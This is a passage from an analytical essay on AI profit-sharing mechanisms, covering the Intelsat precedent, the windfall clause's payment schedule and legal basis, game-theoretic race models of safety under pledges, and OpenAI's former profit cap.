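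The interim treaty also promised that any permanent arrangement would protect the members' investments and let all of them help set policy. The permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40 percent, however much the United States used the system. Under *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization “INTELSAT”* (1971), each member's investment share followed its use of the satellites, and members received repayment of their capital and compensation for its use. Each country had one vote in an assembly of governments, which needed a two-thirds majority on matters of substance, although much of its role was to give views and recommendations.

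Forethought explains that the Americans expected their lead to shrink, so they traded later influence for speed and control at the start. They wanted an early success in the space race and a system that would win friends in poorer countries. They also needed foreign governments to allow ground stations and agree on radio frequencies. An AI developer that expects to grow stronger has reason to wait rather than settle early, and Forethought accepts that growing American dominance could make the United States less willing to make such a trade over AI.

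AT&T was the closest counterpart in this story to a modern AI developer. It handled almost all international calls from the United States and planned a global satellite system of its own. Congress instead created a new company, Comsat, in 1962 to represent the country and manage the system. Telephone and telegraph companies could buy half of Comsat's shares, and the public could buy the other half. AT&T bought about 29 percent of the company, but the carriers together chose only six of its fifteen directors.

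Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* adapts the model to AI, with votes tied to equity and 52 percent for the United States. The essay tentatively argues that this would be better than regulated private companies, but warns of bureaucracy, poor decisions and the abuse of power that greater centralisation might allow. Military uses would also make AI harder to share than a telephone service. America's allies do have one advantage they lacked in 1964, because American AI developers depend on chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines. This advantage would fade if the United States built its own chip industry or had already bought enough chips.

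Intelsat's voting system did not last. Competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables weakened its position, and its members privatised it in 2001. Under the amended treaty, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), governments no longer run the satellites. They still have one vote each, which they use to supervise a private company through a contract that covers worldwide service, vulnerable customers and fair access.

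### Whether the public can keep its word

All these offers except immediate payment in full depend on what later governments do. If the controller in the earlier example thought it had only an even chance of receiving its $2 trillion and would otherwise get $10 billion, its thresholds would halve. It would refuse the offer once *p* passed about 0.38 with logarithmic utility, or 0.10 with linear utility.

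The United States has a poor record of keeping international promises when the prize turns out to be valuable. Bostrom's example is the atomic bomb. Roosevelt agreed with Churchill during the war that full cooperation on atomic energy would continue afterwards unless both sides agreed to end it. Congress ended that cooperation in 1946, a year after the bomb worked. Even a ratified treaty gives limited protection, because American courts follow a later statute that contradicts it.

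Bostrom has more faith in ordinary property law. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires due process and just compensation when the government takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue under it. This would help a developer whose shares the government seized, but it would do much less against taxes, since courts seldom treat a tax as a taking. A later Congress could tax away most of the profits without seizing any shares. Przeworski's doubt about promises on future tax rates applies here too.

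The cancellation of gold clauses in the 1930s is less reassuring than Bostrom's account suggests. Many American bonds promised repayment in gold or its value, and Congress cancelled these promises in 1933. In *Perry v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court held that Congress had no power to cancel the promise in the government's own bonds, though Bostrom says it upheld the cancellation. The Court still gave the bondholder nothing extra because he had not shown a loss. An AI founder could likewise win on the law and receive nothing extra.

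A contract may give a developer better protection. In the 1980s, US regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting rules. Congress withdrew the rules in 1989, and in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) the Supreme Court held the government liable for damages. A developer could ask for a similar contract that promised compensation for any special tax on AI profits. Congress would remain free to pass the tax, but having to pay compensation would discourage it. The developer would still have to trust the courts to award an enormous sum and the government to pay it.

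Bostrom's other safeguards rely less on trust. A company could keep some of its data centres abroad, where the host government could not easily seize them. Several countries could also hold digital keys that keep the data centres running. Suppose nine countries each hold a key and the machines need regular signals from four of them. It would then take six countries withholding their signals to stop the machines. If the United States broke its promise to investors, it might end up with data centres that didn't work.

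These safeguards give a veto to the foreign countries that hold the keys, much as Myanmar's generals kept one for themselves, and those countries could use it for purposes other than protecting investors. An American government might reasonably refuse such terms. If the founder were paid in cash or a broad mix of shares in other companies, a dispute over the AI firm would put less of the payment at risk, though the money could still be taxed later. The two sides could also exchange votes for money in stages, so that neither had to trust the other with everything at once. That would work only while each still had something the other wanted, and a developer whose systems were improving quickly might not need the later payments by the time they were due.

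## The windfall clause: how the payment is calculated and who receives it

The windfall clause, a firm's advance promise to share extremely large profits, is the most detailed proposal so far for a payment from the developer. In their 2020 report from the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, O'Keefe and colleagues offer the payment schedule as an illustration and say they are not very confident that companies should adopt the clause.

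### The schedule

The payment depends on a firm's yearly profit before income tax, measured as a share of gross world product (GWP). Each rate applies only to the profit within its band, as with income tax brackets.

| Profit as a share of GWP | Rate on profit in this band | Band at 2018 GWP ($85.8 trillion) | Band at 2025 GWP (about $117 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Up to $86 billion | Up to $117 billion |
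| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $86 billion to $858 billion | $117 billion to $1.17 trillion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $858 billion to $8.6 trillion | $1.17 trillion to $11.7 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Above $8.6 trillion | Above $11.7 trillion |

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a firm that earns $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when an OECD forecast puts gross world product at $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. The firm gives nothing from its first $268 billion. It gives 1 percent of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, or just under 10 percent of its profit. A firm whose profit equaled a fifth of gross world product would give away about a third of it.

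The $488 billion a year would exceed the $428 billion Americans gave to charity in 2018, so it could pay for a great deal of aid. But it would give each person an income of only about $49 a year if it were divided equally among roughly 10 billion people in 2060.

In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues found only one company above the 0.1 percent line. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, made a profit of $111 billion in 2018, or 0.129 percent of GWP. Apple came second with about $60 billion. Both figures are profits after tax, but the clause counts profit before tax. Before tax, Aramco made more than $200 billion and Apple about $73 billion, so Aramco was still the only company above the line.

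Alphabet, which owns Google, made about $159 billion before tax in 2025, well above that year's windfall threshold of $117 billion. Nvidia (about $140 billion), Apple ($133 billion) and Microsoft ($124 billion) also passed it in their nearest financial years. If all four had signed the clause, Alphabet would have owed about $420 million and the four together a little under $1 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic each had 2025 revenue, before any costs, far below $117 billion. To reach the 20 percent band, a firm would need more than seven times Alphabet's profit.

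### What the schedule is meant to achieve

O'Keefe and colleagues set six aims for the payment schedule. It should be easy for outsiders to work out what a firm owes (transparency), and the amount should depend on the size of the world economy (scale-sensitivity). Payments should be large enough to help with the problems AI causes (adequacy), but firms should start making small payments before the windfall arrives (pre-windfall commitment). A firm should never end up with less money because it earned more (incentive alignment), and signing should not leave it too weak to compete with firms that haven't signed (competitiveness).

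The bands serve the incentive aim because each rate applies only to the profit within its band. A firm that earns one dollar more than 1 percent of GWP owes only 20 cents more. If the clause instead took 20 percent of a firm's entire profit above that threshold, a firm with a profit of $1.17 trillion at 2025 values would owe about $10.5 billion, but one more dollar of profit would raise the bill to $234 billion. The firm would keep more by stopping at $1.17 trillion than by earning any larger amount up to about $1.45 trillion, so its managers would have a good reason to waste money or delay sales.

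Small early payments serve partly to prepare the firm and the recipients for larger ones. A firm that has paid 1 percent for several years will find it harder to argue later that it never meant the clause to be binding, and the recipients can settle how to spend the money while the sums are small. The 1 percent rate is modest, since a typical Fortune 500 company already gives about that share of its pre-tax profit to charity. The 20 percent rate is close to the US federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent, but a signatory would owe it on top of its taxes.

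Basing the payment on a firm's total profit keeps the calculation simple. In their short conference paper, O'Keefe and colleagues define a windfall as profits that a firm could earn only through transformative breakthroughs in AI. But nobody applying the payment schedule would have to prove which dollars came from AI, so the schedule can include even an oil company.

Because the bands are percentages of GWP, a company would owe less on the same profit if AI made the whole economy grow. The $5 trillion example uses an ordinary growth forecast, which O'Keefe and colleagues keep for simplicity even though advanced AI might make it far too low. If GWP were twice as large, the same profit would be just under 1 percent of it, and the payment would drop from $488 billion to about $45 billion. The public would be richer on average, but people who had lost their jobs might not be.

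The schedule also applies to each firm separately. At 2025 values, a single developer earning 3.6 percent of GWP would owe about $619 billion, while four developers earning 0.9 percent each would owe about $37 billion in total, though their combined earnings would be the same. The clause therefore works better if one developer dominates than if several share the profits.

### Payment in shares, without votes

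Profit is only one possible measure. O'Keefe and colleagues think a clause based on market value is especially promising, because managers can't easily push the share price down without upsetting shareholders. But a firm could then owe money in a year when it made a loss. Such a clause might also apply much sooner to companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which investors value highly long before they make large profits.

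A firm could also pay in new shares once its profit or market value passed a set level. If it had 900 shares and issued another 100 to a charity, the charity would receive a tenth of every later dividend, and the other shareholders' portions would shrink. Alternatively, the firm could give the charity contingent convertible bonds in advance, which the charity could turn into shares only if the firm earned windfall profits.

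A signatory may struggle to raise money if investors prefer a rival that has not promised away a fifth of its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues see shares as a possible solution. If the charity held ordinary shares, the signatory could offer new investors preferred shares, which have an earlier claim on the profits. But this helps the new investors at the charity's expense, since the firm could keep selling shares that rank ahead of the charity's.

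The rates could also rise smoothly instead of in steps, or a firm could promise less if it was already likely to earn a windfall when it signed. The second change might persuade a leading developer to sign, but the public would then get the smallest share from the firm most likely to owe a payment. Another version of the clause is a profit cap like OpenAI's.

Payment in shares could have given outsiders some control, but O'Keefe and colleagues recommend non-voting shares, mainly for legal reasons. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors who transfer control of a company must generally try to get the best price for it, which is hard to reconcile with giving it away. They acknowledge that a minority stake would avoid this problem, so Delaware law does not rule out giving the charity some votes.

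As O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge, their proposed clause does not distribute control, so the controller stays in charge. They leave the question of who should have control for later work. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes the clause as a middle way of sharing profits, and it also treats sharing profits as a separate aim from sharing governance.

### Who would receive the money

The clause would send the money to a "distributor", an organisation that spends it or passes it on. O'Keefe and colleagues want the distributor to be effective, accountable and legitimate, and to suit the firm well enough that it will sign, though they admit these aims can conflict.

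Who receives the money depends partly on what counts as effective. If the distributor tried to do the most good per dollar, much of the money might go to preventing malaria in poor countries, which the charity evaluator GiveWell rated as more cost-effective than giving people cash. If it tried to repair the damage done by AI, more would go to people who had lost their jobs to AI, many of them in rich countries. *Democratising AI* makes a case for paying people whether or not AI has harmed them, because generative AI draws its value from centuries of human work and creativity.

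O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three possible distributors. The first is a fund run by experts in fields such as public health and economics. Several managers would have to approve each grant, no manager could approve one that mainly benefited their own country, and the fund could limit how much any one country received. American charities often escape close supervision because usually only a state attorney general can sue their managers for misusing money. The fund's charter could therefore let an independent party inspect its work and sue its managers, an idea they borrow from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne.

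The second sketch is a Windfall Trust, with every living person as an equal beneficiary. Beneficiaries could sue the trustees, as they can in an ordinary trust. To guard against seizure, there could be several trusts in different countries, and a trust that fell under a government's control would stop receiving money.

In the third sketch, teams of specialists would use AI to work towards the United Nations' development goals. An oversight body would divide the money among the teams, and its board might include governments, development experts, elected representatives and AI companies.

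Giving AI companies a place on that board shows how accommodating firms can weaken accountability. The distributor is supposed to limit powerful people's influence over the money, yet O'Keefe and colleagues would also give firms some say in how it is spent, to make signing more attractive. They suggest a firm could pay part of what it owes in its own AI systems, if the teams asked for them. A fund that relied on the developer for its income, its tools and some of its board members would be poorly placed to criticise the developer.

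To make the distributor more legitimate, a windfall clause might let the public elect some of its managers or challenge its decisions in court. These rights would cover only how the distributor spends the money, so a voter could help choose between malaria nets and pensions but could not stop the developer from releasing a dangerous system.

The Windfall Trust might be able to use a developer's payments to gain control of that developer. O'Keefe and colleagues mention that the trust might offer to buy the firm or its assets, which would return some of the donated money to investors. This is unlikely for the firm in their example. At fifteen times its yearly profit, it would be worth $75 trillion, more than 150 years of its payments, and a founder who held most of the votes could still refuse to sell.

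### Whether directors may sign

Directors of an American company have to act in its interests, so shareholders might object to a promise to give away a large part of its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that Delaware law allows directors to sign such a promise. Delaware companies can give to charity, and courts seldom overrule a careful business decision by directors who have nothing personal to gain from it. A donation can also benefit the company by winning goodwill from customers, employees and governments.

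The gift must also be reasonable. As a rough guide, Delaware courts use the federal limit on tax deductions for company donations, which was 10 percent of taxable income. The only Delaware case on the size of a gift is *Sullivan v. Hammer*, about a company's donation to a museum. One side valued the donation at 7 percent of the company's net income and the other at 15 to 17 percent. The court approved a settlement that included the donation without deciding which side was right.

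A payment under the clause could be much larger than 10 percent of profits. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors make it. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax, which would have been absurd pay for running a $100 million company. But the options were probably reasonable when Facebook granted them, because nobody knew how valuable it would become.

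O'Keefe and colleagues estimate what it would cost a firm to sign the clause in 2019. They assume a 1 percent chance that the firm will owe $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards, and they discount later payments by 10 percent a year. This gives an expected cost of $649 million, about 60 percent more than the $414 million given in 2015 by the drug company Gilead Sciences, that year's largest corporate donor. Both amounts are in 2010 dollars.

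The calculation mistakenly multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay, whereas a 10 percent discount rate means dividing by 1.1. Correcting this gives an expected cost of about $1.1 billion. The error hardly weakens the argument, because the figure covers every payment the firm might ever make, while Gilead's covers a single year.

The odds of having to pay matter far more. If a developer had an even chance of owing the same $488 billion a year, starting in five years, the expected cost of signing would be about $1.7 trillion, and its directors would struggle to defend that as an ordinary charitable gift. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that signing could breach directors' duties if windfall profits were imminent. The legal case for signing therefore weakens as a firm becomes more likely to owe large payments, and is weakest for a developer that is about to become dominant.

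An unhappy shareholder would probably have three years from the signing to sue, and continuing payments would not restart that period. No court has yet applied any of this law to a windfall clause. O'Keefe and colleagues also look at China, where company law requires firms to bear social responsibilities, but they stress that none of them is an expert on Chinese law. A later project was meant to cover seven common-law jurisdictions. Its third instalment, *England & Wales & Windfalls*, covers English law, but the project's author shelved it in 2023 because of other research commitments.

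### Who has signed, and what came next

No AI company is publicly known to have signed a binding windfall clause as of October 2026. OpenAI had chosen its own profit cap instead, although it helped fund the 2020 report and employed its lead author when the report came out.

The Windfall Trust became a real organisation. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* gives an early description of it that is close to the 2020 sketch. The trust would hold donated AI profits on behalf of all humanity and pay a basic income, starting with the poorest people and gradually raising the minimum. Anna Yelizarova, one of the trust's founding researchers, developed a related idea for a global dividend in *The Missing Institution*.

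In 2025 and 2026, the Windfall Trust worked mainly on advice for governments. IACC's *Adrian Brown*, a profile of the trust's chief executive, describes the trust as a nonprofit that helps governments and communities prepare for lost jobs, concentrated wealth and shrinking tax revenue. The trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents a collection of policy ideas for governments with no plan for a large economic disruption. The trust also started a fortnightly newsletter on AI economics.

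OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* lists working groups that the trust will run in the United States, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Latin America, plus one on international coordination. They will study taxes, jobs and welfare under different AI scenarios. Their research could help a government design a tax on AI profits, but it does not bind any developer to pay.

AI companies and their foundations have also shown some interest in sharing profits, without committing to a windfall clause. OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* says windfall mechanisms are worth studying and piloting. Anthropic has proposed policies that would expand as unemployment rises. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, these begin with wage insurance and accounts that give people some capital. Payments resembling a basic income, and new kinds of tax to fund them, would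 come only if unemployment reached unprecedented levels. A government would have to pass those taxes before any developer, including Anthropic, owed anything under them.

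## Why firms might sign a windfall clause, and why a leader might refuse

A windfall clause commits a developer to pay and guarantees it nothing in return, so a firm that signs must be hoping for indirect benefits, such as lower staff costs, a friendlier government or a less dangerous race to build advanced AI.

### What a firm might gain by signing

Signing would cost a typical firm little. In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, with the discounting corrected, the expected cost is about $1.1 billion. The benefits could start straight away. AI researchers at Google and Microsoft have protested against some uses of their work, and a firm that had promised to share its profits might find it easier to hire such people. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 percent lower wages than firms with a poor one. Some of that gap may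 reflect the kinds of work these firms do, but an AI firm with a payroll of $5 billion a year would need a permanent saving of only just over 2 percent to cover the whole cost, at the same 10 percent discount rate.

Signing might also make heavy taxes or nationalisation less likely. If one company earned a large part of the world's income while many people lost their jobs, voters would press governments to take some of it, so a firm that refused to sign might not keep all its profits either. One precedent is the mining company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga in the Belgian Congo, which made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb and began to worry about nationalisation. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor turned it down because he didn't want to draw attention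 to the size of the profits.

A private contract cannot stop a government from also taxing the windfall. Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the windfall payment and the tax could together exceed the profit. If the clause took 50 cents of each extra dollar before tax, and a government then raised its corporate tax to 60 percent with no deduction for the donation, the firm would owe $1.10 on every extra dollar. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an independent body could let a well-designed tax replace some or all of the windfall payment.

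These benefits can outweigh the cost only while a windfall is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a firm with a clear prospect of a windfall will be less willing to sign, and they treat a signature as evidence that the firm does not expect one soon.

### How a pledge could make a race safer

A firm that does expect a windfall might still sign if the clause made its rivals less reckless. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies this possibility by adding a clause to the AI race model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016.

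Each firm in the model has a capability, the speed at which it could develop transformative AI without precautions. It then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, the chance that its system will avoid a disaster if it wins. Precautions slow the firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the firm with the highest score wins. The lead, Δ, is the gap in capability between the top two firms. A firm that wins without a disaster gets 1, and a disaster leaves every firm with 0.

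Enmity, *e*, measures how much a firm dislikes losing to a rival. At 0, it is just as happy for the rival to win, and at 1 it considers the rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If all the firms know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety, *s*, is

*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1

The winner's payoff is *s* and each loser's payoff is (1 − *e*) × *s*.

Suppose enmity is 0.8 and the lead is 0.3. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 / 0.8, or 0.375. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety below 0.075, and winning that way would be worth slightly less than 0.075. Losing is worth (1 − 0.8) × 0.375, which is also 0.075, so the runner-up has no reason to overtake. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by cutting its safety enough to win.

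The clause adds a pledge, *τ*, which is the share of the prize that the winner gives away. It also adds donation enmity, *d*, which measures how firms feel about the causes that receive the money. At 0, they value a donated dollar as much as one they keep, and at 1 they consider the donation as bad as a disaster. The equations become

*s* = Δ(1 − *τd*) / [*e*(1 − *τ*)], up to a maximum of 1

winner's payoff = (1 − *τd*) × *s*

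loser's payoff = [(1 − *τ*)(1 − *e*) + *τ*(1 − *d*)] × *s*

The table continues the example with a pledge of 0.5 and a donation enmity of 0.2. Its numbers are illustrative, calculated from these equations rather than reported by Bova and colleagues.

| | No clause | Half the prize pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding disaster | 0.375 | 0.675 |
| Winner's payoff | 0.375 | 0.61 |
| Loser's payoff | 0.075 | 0.34 |

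The winner gives away half the prize and is still better off. Because it values the causes it funds, the donation reduces the value of winning only from 1 to 0.9, while the chance of avoiding a disaster nearly doubles. The loser values the same causes, so losing is less bad for it, and the leader can take more care without prompting the runner-up to overtake.

This works only if the losing firm values what the winner gives away. With a donation enmity of 1, the pledge would halve the value of both winning and losing, so safety would stay at 0.375. The size of the pledge also matters. A pledge of about a tenth of profit, as in O'Keefe and colleagues' $5 trillion example, would raise safety only to about 0.41.

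### Why a leader might refuse

Under the same equations, a leader with a bigger advantage has a reason to refuse. If the leader would have been fairly safe anyway, the clause adds little safety and still takes half the prize. With enmity at 0.8 and donation enmity at 0.2, the leader's position changes as follows.

| Lead | Leader's payoff without a clause | Leader's payoff with half the prize pledged | Pledge the leader would like best |
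|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 43% |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 15% |
| 0.8 or more | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0% |

In this model, a leader whose lead exceeds 0.72 does better with no clause than with a pledge of half the prize. It would still accept a smaller pledge up to a lead of 0.8, but beyond that it has no reason to accept any. A controller similarly demands more in return for sharing control as its chance of winning rises.

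In the model, a refusal by a leader this far ahead doesn't reduce safety, because the firm has enough of a lead to be careful without a clause. But the public would lose its share of the profits from the firm most likely to earn a windfall alone.

Bova and colleagues are more optimistic that leaders would sign. They compare a clause that firms choose early, before anyone knows who will lead, with one that firms choose late, once all capabilities are public.

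Their standard case for the early clause has two firms, an enmity of 0.5, and capabilities equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. On average, both firms gain from pledging the entire prize if donation enmity is at most about 0.4. A pledge this large makes winning and losing equally attractive, so neither firm has a reason to cut safety. The highest donation enmity at which firms would sign is 1 minus their average payoff without a clause, so it rises as the race becomes more dangerous. By this formula it is 0.42 with two firms, 0.54 with three and 0.67 with five. Three or more firms would therefore sign even if they disliked the donations somewhat more than a rival's victory.

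Bova and colleagues show that a leader that is not already fully safe will accept some pledge under a late clause whenever donation enmity is at most 1/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the leader's safety without a clause. This limit is never below 0.5. The leader prefers the smallest pledge that guarantees full safety, (1 − *s*)/(1 − *ds*), the formula used for the last column of the table above. If the leader gains from a late clause, the losers also gain.

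Bova and colleagues conclude that early signatories would rarely want to leave, because firms would often accept a late clause more readily than an early one. They expect the leader to want a weaker clause but to prefer the original to none at all. Their equations give this conclusion less support. A leader may be willing to sign some late clause without wanting to keep the early one, which is often much larger. In their standard case, if both firms have pledged everything and donation enmity is 0.2, the clause gives the leader a payoff of 0.8. The leader would do better with no clause whenever its lead is above 0.4, which happens in 64 percent of races. The averages that Bova and colleagues use to compare the two clauses obscure this problem. They treat a fully safe leader as willing to sign at a donation enmity of up to 0.5, even though any pledge to causes it values less than its own profits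 would leave that leader worse off.

### Everyone joins, keeps their word and pays for safety in speed

The results also depend on every competitor joining. Bova and colleagues propose that the clause should take effect only once all of them have signed, so no firm risks giving away its winnings while its rivals keep theirs. But this lets any firm block the clause, including a leader that is far enough ahead not to want it.

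A clause that binds only some firms may do little to slow the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three firms that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. It assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, so its results are only illustrative. If arriving early no longer helped a firm win the prize, the chance would fall to 12 percent. A common limit on research would reduce it to 6 percent. One firm slowing down alone would reduce the risk much less, because its rivals would slow down only partly.

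Gan does not include a windfall clause, but the model's payoffs suggest what one would do. If every firm gave away the same fraction of all its profits and cared nothing for the recipients, no firm would change its speed, because the payoff from every choice would shrink in proportion. Racing firms accept another month's delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard, a measure of the total risk, by at least 0.083. A clause that took half of only the winner's extra prize would lower that threshold to about 0.058, while a common limit would lower it to 0.0025. Sharing the winnings would therefore be a weak substitute for an agreement about speed.

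Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on how fast they develop AI, so each firm would still gain as much from speeding up as it would without the accord.

Bova and colleagues also assume that the winner pays. They acknowledge that a firm with a windfall might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings, which would make breach tempting. They argue that firms would benefit from finding a way to bind themselves, but this applies before the race ends. Afterwards, the winner has already benefited from safer rivals, and paying only costs it money.

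Finally, the model assumes that every precaution slows development and that a windfall always comes with some risk of disaster. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) gives a reason to think that safety can also bring in revenue. Businesses that build products on an AI model bear some of the losses when it is unsafe, so its developer can charge them more for a safer one. Competition among those businesses generally leads to more investment in safety. A leader with such customers would have a reason to be careful even without a clause, so it would gain less from signing. But customers pay mainly to avoid their own losses, and may not pay much to prevent a disaster that would hurt everyone.

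### Who receives the money, and who decides

The race model treats donations as gifts to causes that the winner and losers value equally. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, instead gives part of the prize directly to the rival. In this model, two players decide when to deploy a very capable AI system. A disaster would cost both of them the same whoever deployed first, so making it worse doesn't make either more willing to wait. Giving the loser a share of the prize does. Tan calculates the smallest share at which neither player deploys before it would be worthwhile for the two together:

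critical share = (1 − *π*)*D* / [*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*]

Here *π* is the chance that the system is safe, *D* is the cost of a disaster to each player, and *I* is the cost of deployment. Suppose deployment costs $1 trillion, a disaster would cost each player $20 trillion, and the system has a 90 percent chance of being safe. The loser must then receive 40 percent of the prize. As the disaster gets worse, the critical share approaches half.

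Tan suggests the windfall clause as a way to provide this share, but the clause O'Keefe and colleagues describe would send the money to a charity or a global fund. A fund that paid everyone equally would give the rival's owners almost nothing. Bostrom's plan to let rival countries buy shares in the same company comes closer to what this model requires.

A developer that fears a reckless rival may refuse even an equal split, because money does not reduce that fear. In the same example, if the developer believes its own system is 90 percent likely to be safe and the rival's is 80 percent likely, going first would reduce its expected disaster costs by $2 trillion.

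Larks objects that a clause could make the race worse if the winning firm's chief executive controlled the donations. Suppose the firm earns $1 trillion and its chief executive owns a tenth of it. Without a clause, the chief executive's share of the profit is $100 billion. With a clause that takes half, that share falls to $50 billion, but the chief executive also directs $500 billion in gifts. That money couldn't go to personal luxuries, but it could go to political causes, which many very rich people care about more. Rival executives who hate those causes would have a stronger reason to win. Some of them probably own part of the winning firm through pension or index funds, so the clause would also reduce what they receive if they lose.

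The race model supports this objection if each firm expects to choose its own causes. In the earlier example, with an enmity of 0.8, a lead of 0.3 and half the prize pledged, suppose the winner values its chosen causes as highly as its own profits, and the loser dislikes them as much as it dislikes the rival's victory. The clause then leaves safety unchanged at 0.375. If the loser's dislike of the causes is 0.9 rather than 0.8, safety falls to about 0.35.

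One reply is that an independent trust should hold the money. In O'Keefe and colleagues' sketches, the money already goes to a separate distributor, as a commenter on the post noted. Larks answered that no firm was known to have set up a legally binding trust of this kind, and that managers would probably have a lot of influence over its design. Larks thought oversight by the company's own board would help less, because many technology founders hold extra votes or fill their boards with friends.

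A trust would therefore answer the objection only if the firms all named the same beneficiaries before anyone knew who would win. Larks considers options such as the US government, the United Nations and equal cash payments to everyone in the world, and finds none ideal. Equal payments leave the winner the least room for favouritism, though they would be hard to deliver everywhere. The firms would also have to give up some of the influence over spending that O'Keefe and colleagues were willing to leave them as an incentive to sign.

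### Whether investors would choose other firms

O'Keefe and colleagues worry that investors' preference for firms that have not signed could leave the less public-spirited firms with the most money. They say the clause may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably creates perverse incentives.

The size of the disadvantage depends on how much of a firm's value comes from the chance of a windfall. Suppose that chance accounts for 30 percent of what investors think a firm is worth, and the clause would take a fifth of the windfall. Signing lowers the firm's value by 6 percent, so it has to sell about 6 percent more shares to raise the same amount. If the chance accounts for 90 percent of the firm's value and the clause would take half, signing lowers its value by 45 percent, and it has to sell about 82 percent more shares. A small firm with a distant prospect of a windfall could accept the first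 increase, but a leading developer that needs hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres would struggle with the second.

Paying the charity in shares, the remedy O'Keefe and colleagues propose, does little by itself. A company that owes $1 billion in cash can raise it by selling new shares, and one that owes $1 billion in shares can spend that amount buying back others, so the owners bear the cost either way. Preferred shares have an earlier claim on profits, which protects new investors mainly when there isn't enough money to pay every shareholder. The clause, however, requires large payments only when the firm is extraordinarily profitable. To attract investors, preferred shares would have to give them a larger part of the windfall.

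A firm could instead exempt all shares issued after it signs. New investors would then lose nothing, but the firm could easily escape its promise. Three founders might sign the clause while they own the whole company and then sell exempt shares for years, until the original shares make up only 1 percent of the company. They could then buy back that 1 percent with money from another sale.

The commitment would be harder to escape if the firm gave ordinary shares to a trust when it signed, while they were still cheap. Later investors would know how much of the company the trust owned and could pay correspondingly less, so most of the cost would fall on the founders and early backers. They would also have to sell more of the company than a rival without a trust to raise the same money. If every serious competitor had made the same gift, none would be at a disadvantage, but a leader that refused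 could raise money more cheaply than the firms that had signed.

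## Profit caps: what happened to OpenAI's limit on investor returns

Like a windfall clause, a profit cap makes the developer pay, but it limits what the owners can keep instead of setting what they must give away. OpenAI had one from 2019 to 2025, and no investor is known to have reached the limit before the company abolished it.

### How the 2019 cap worked

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders wanted billions of dollars for computing power and staff. In October of that year Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI would probably need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised (Vanian, 2019). A nonprofit has no shares to sell, so OpenAI created a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money.

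Under the terms OpenAI (2019) announced, the first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in. Later investors would each negotiate a cap, which OpenAI expected to be lower as the company progressed. Employees' stakes had caps too. Anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit, whose board also controlled the subsidiary. Only a minority of the board could hold stakes in the subsidiary, and only members without stakes could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission, for instance on payouts.

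In an example TechCrunch gave at the time, an investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and any returns beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

More generally, suppose an investor pays *I* for a fraction *a* of everything the company pays its owners, with a cap of *m* times the investment. If the company pays out a total of *V* over its life, then

investor's payoff = *aV* or *mI*, whichever is smaller

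nonprofit's payoff from that stake = *aV* − *mI*, or nothing if this is negative

The cap starts to bind when *V* reaches *m* × *I*/*a*. Since *I*/*a* is the value of the whole company when the investor buys in, a cap of 100 binds only once the company has paid out 100 times that value. If the $10 million bought 1 percent of a company worth $1 billion, the cap would bind after payouts of $100 billion.

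A later investor might pay $1 billion for 1 percent of the same company, now worth $100 billion, with returns capped at 20 times the investment. This investor could receive $20 billion, and would reach the cap once the company had paid out $2 trillion in total. The multiple is a fifth of the first investor's, but the company has to pay out 20 times as much before any excess goes to the nonprofit. OpenAI's plan to lower the multiple in later rounds therefore did not mean the nonprofit would receive the excess sooner.

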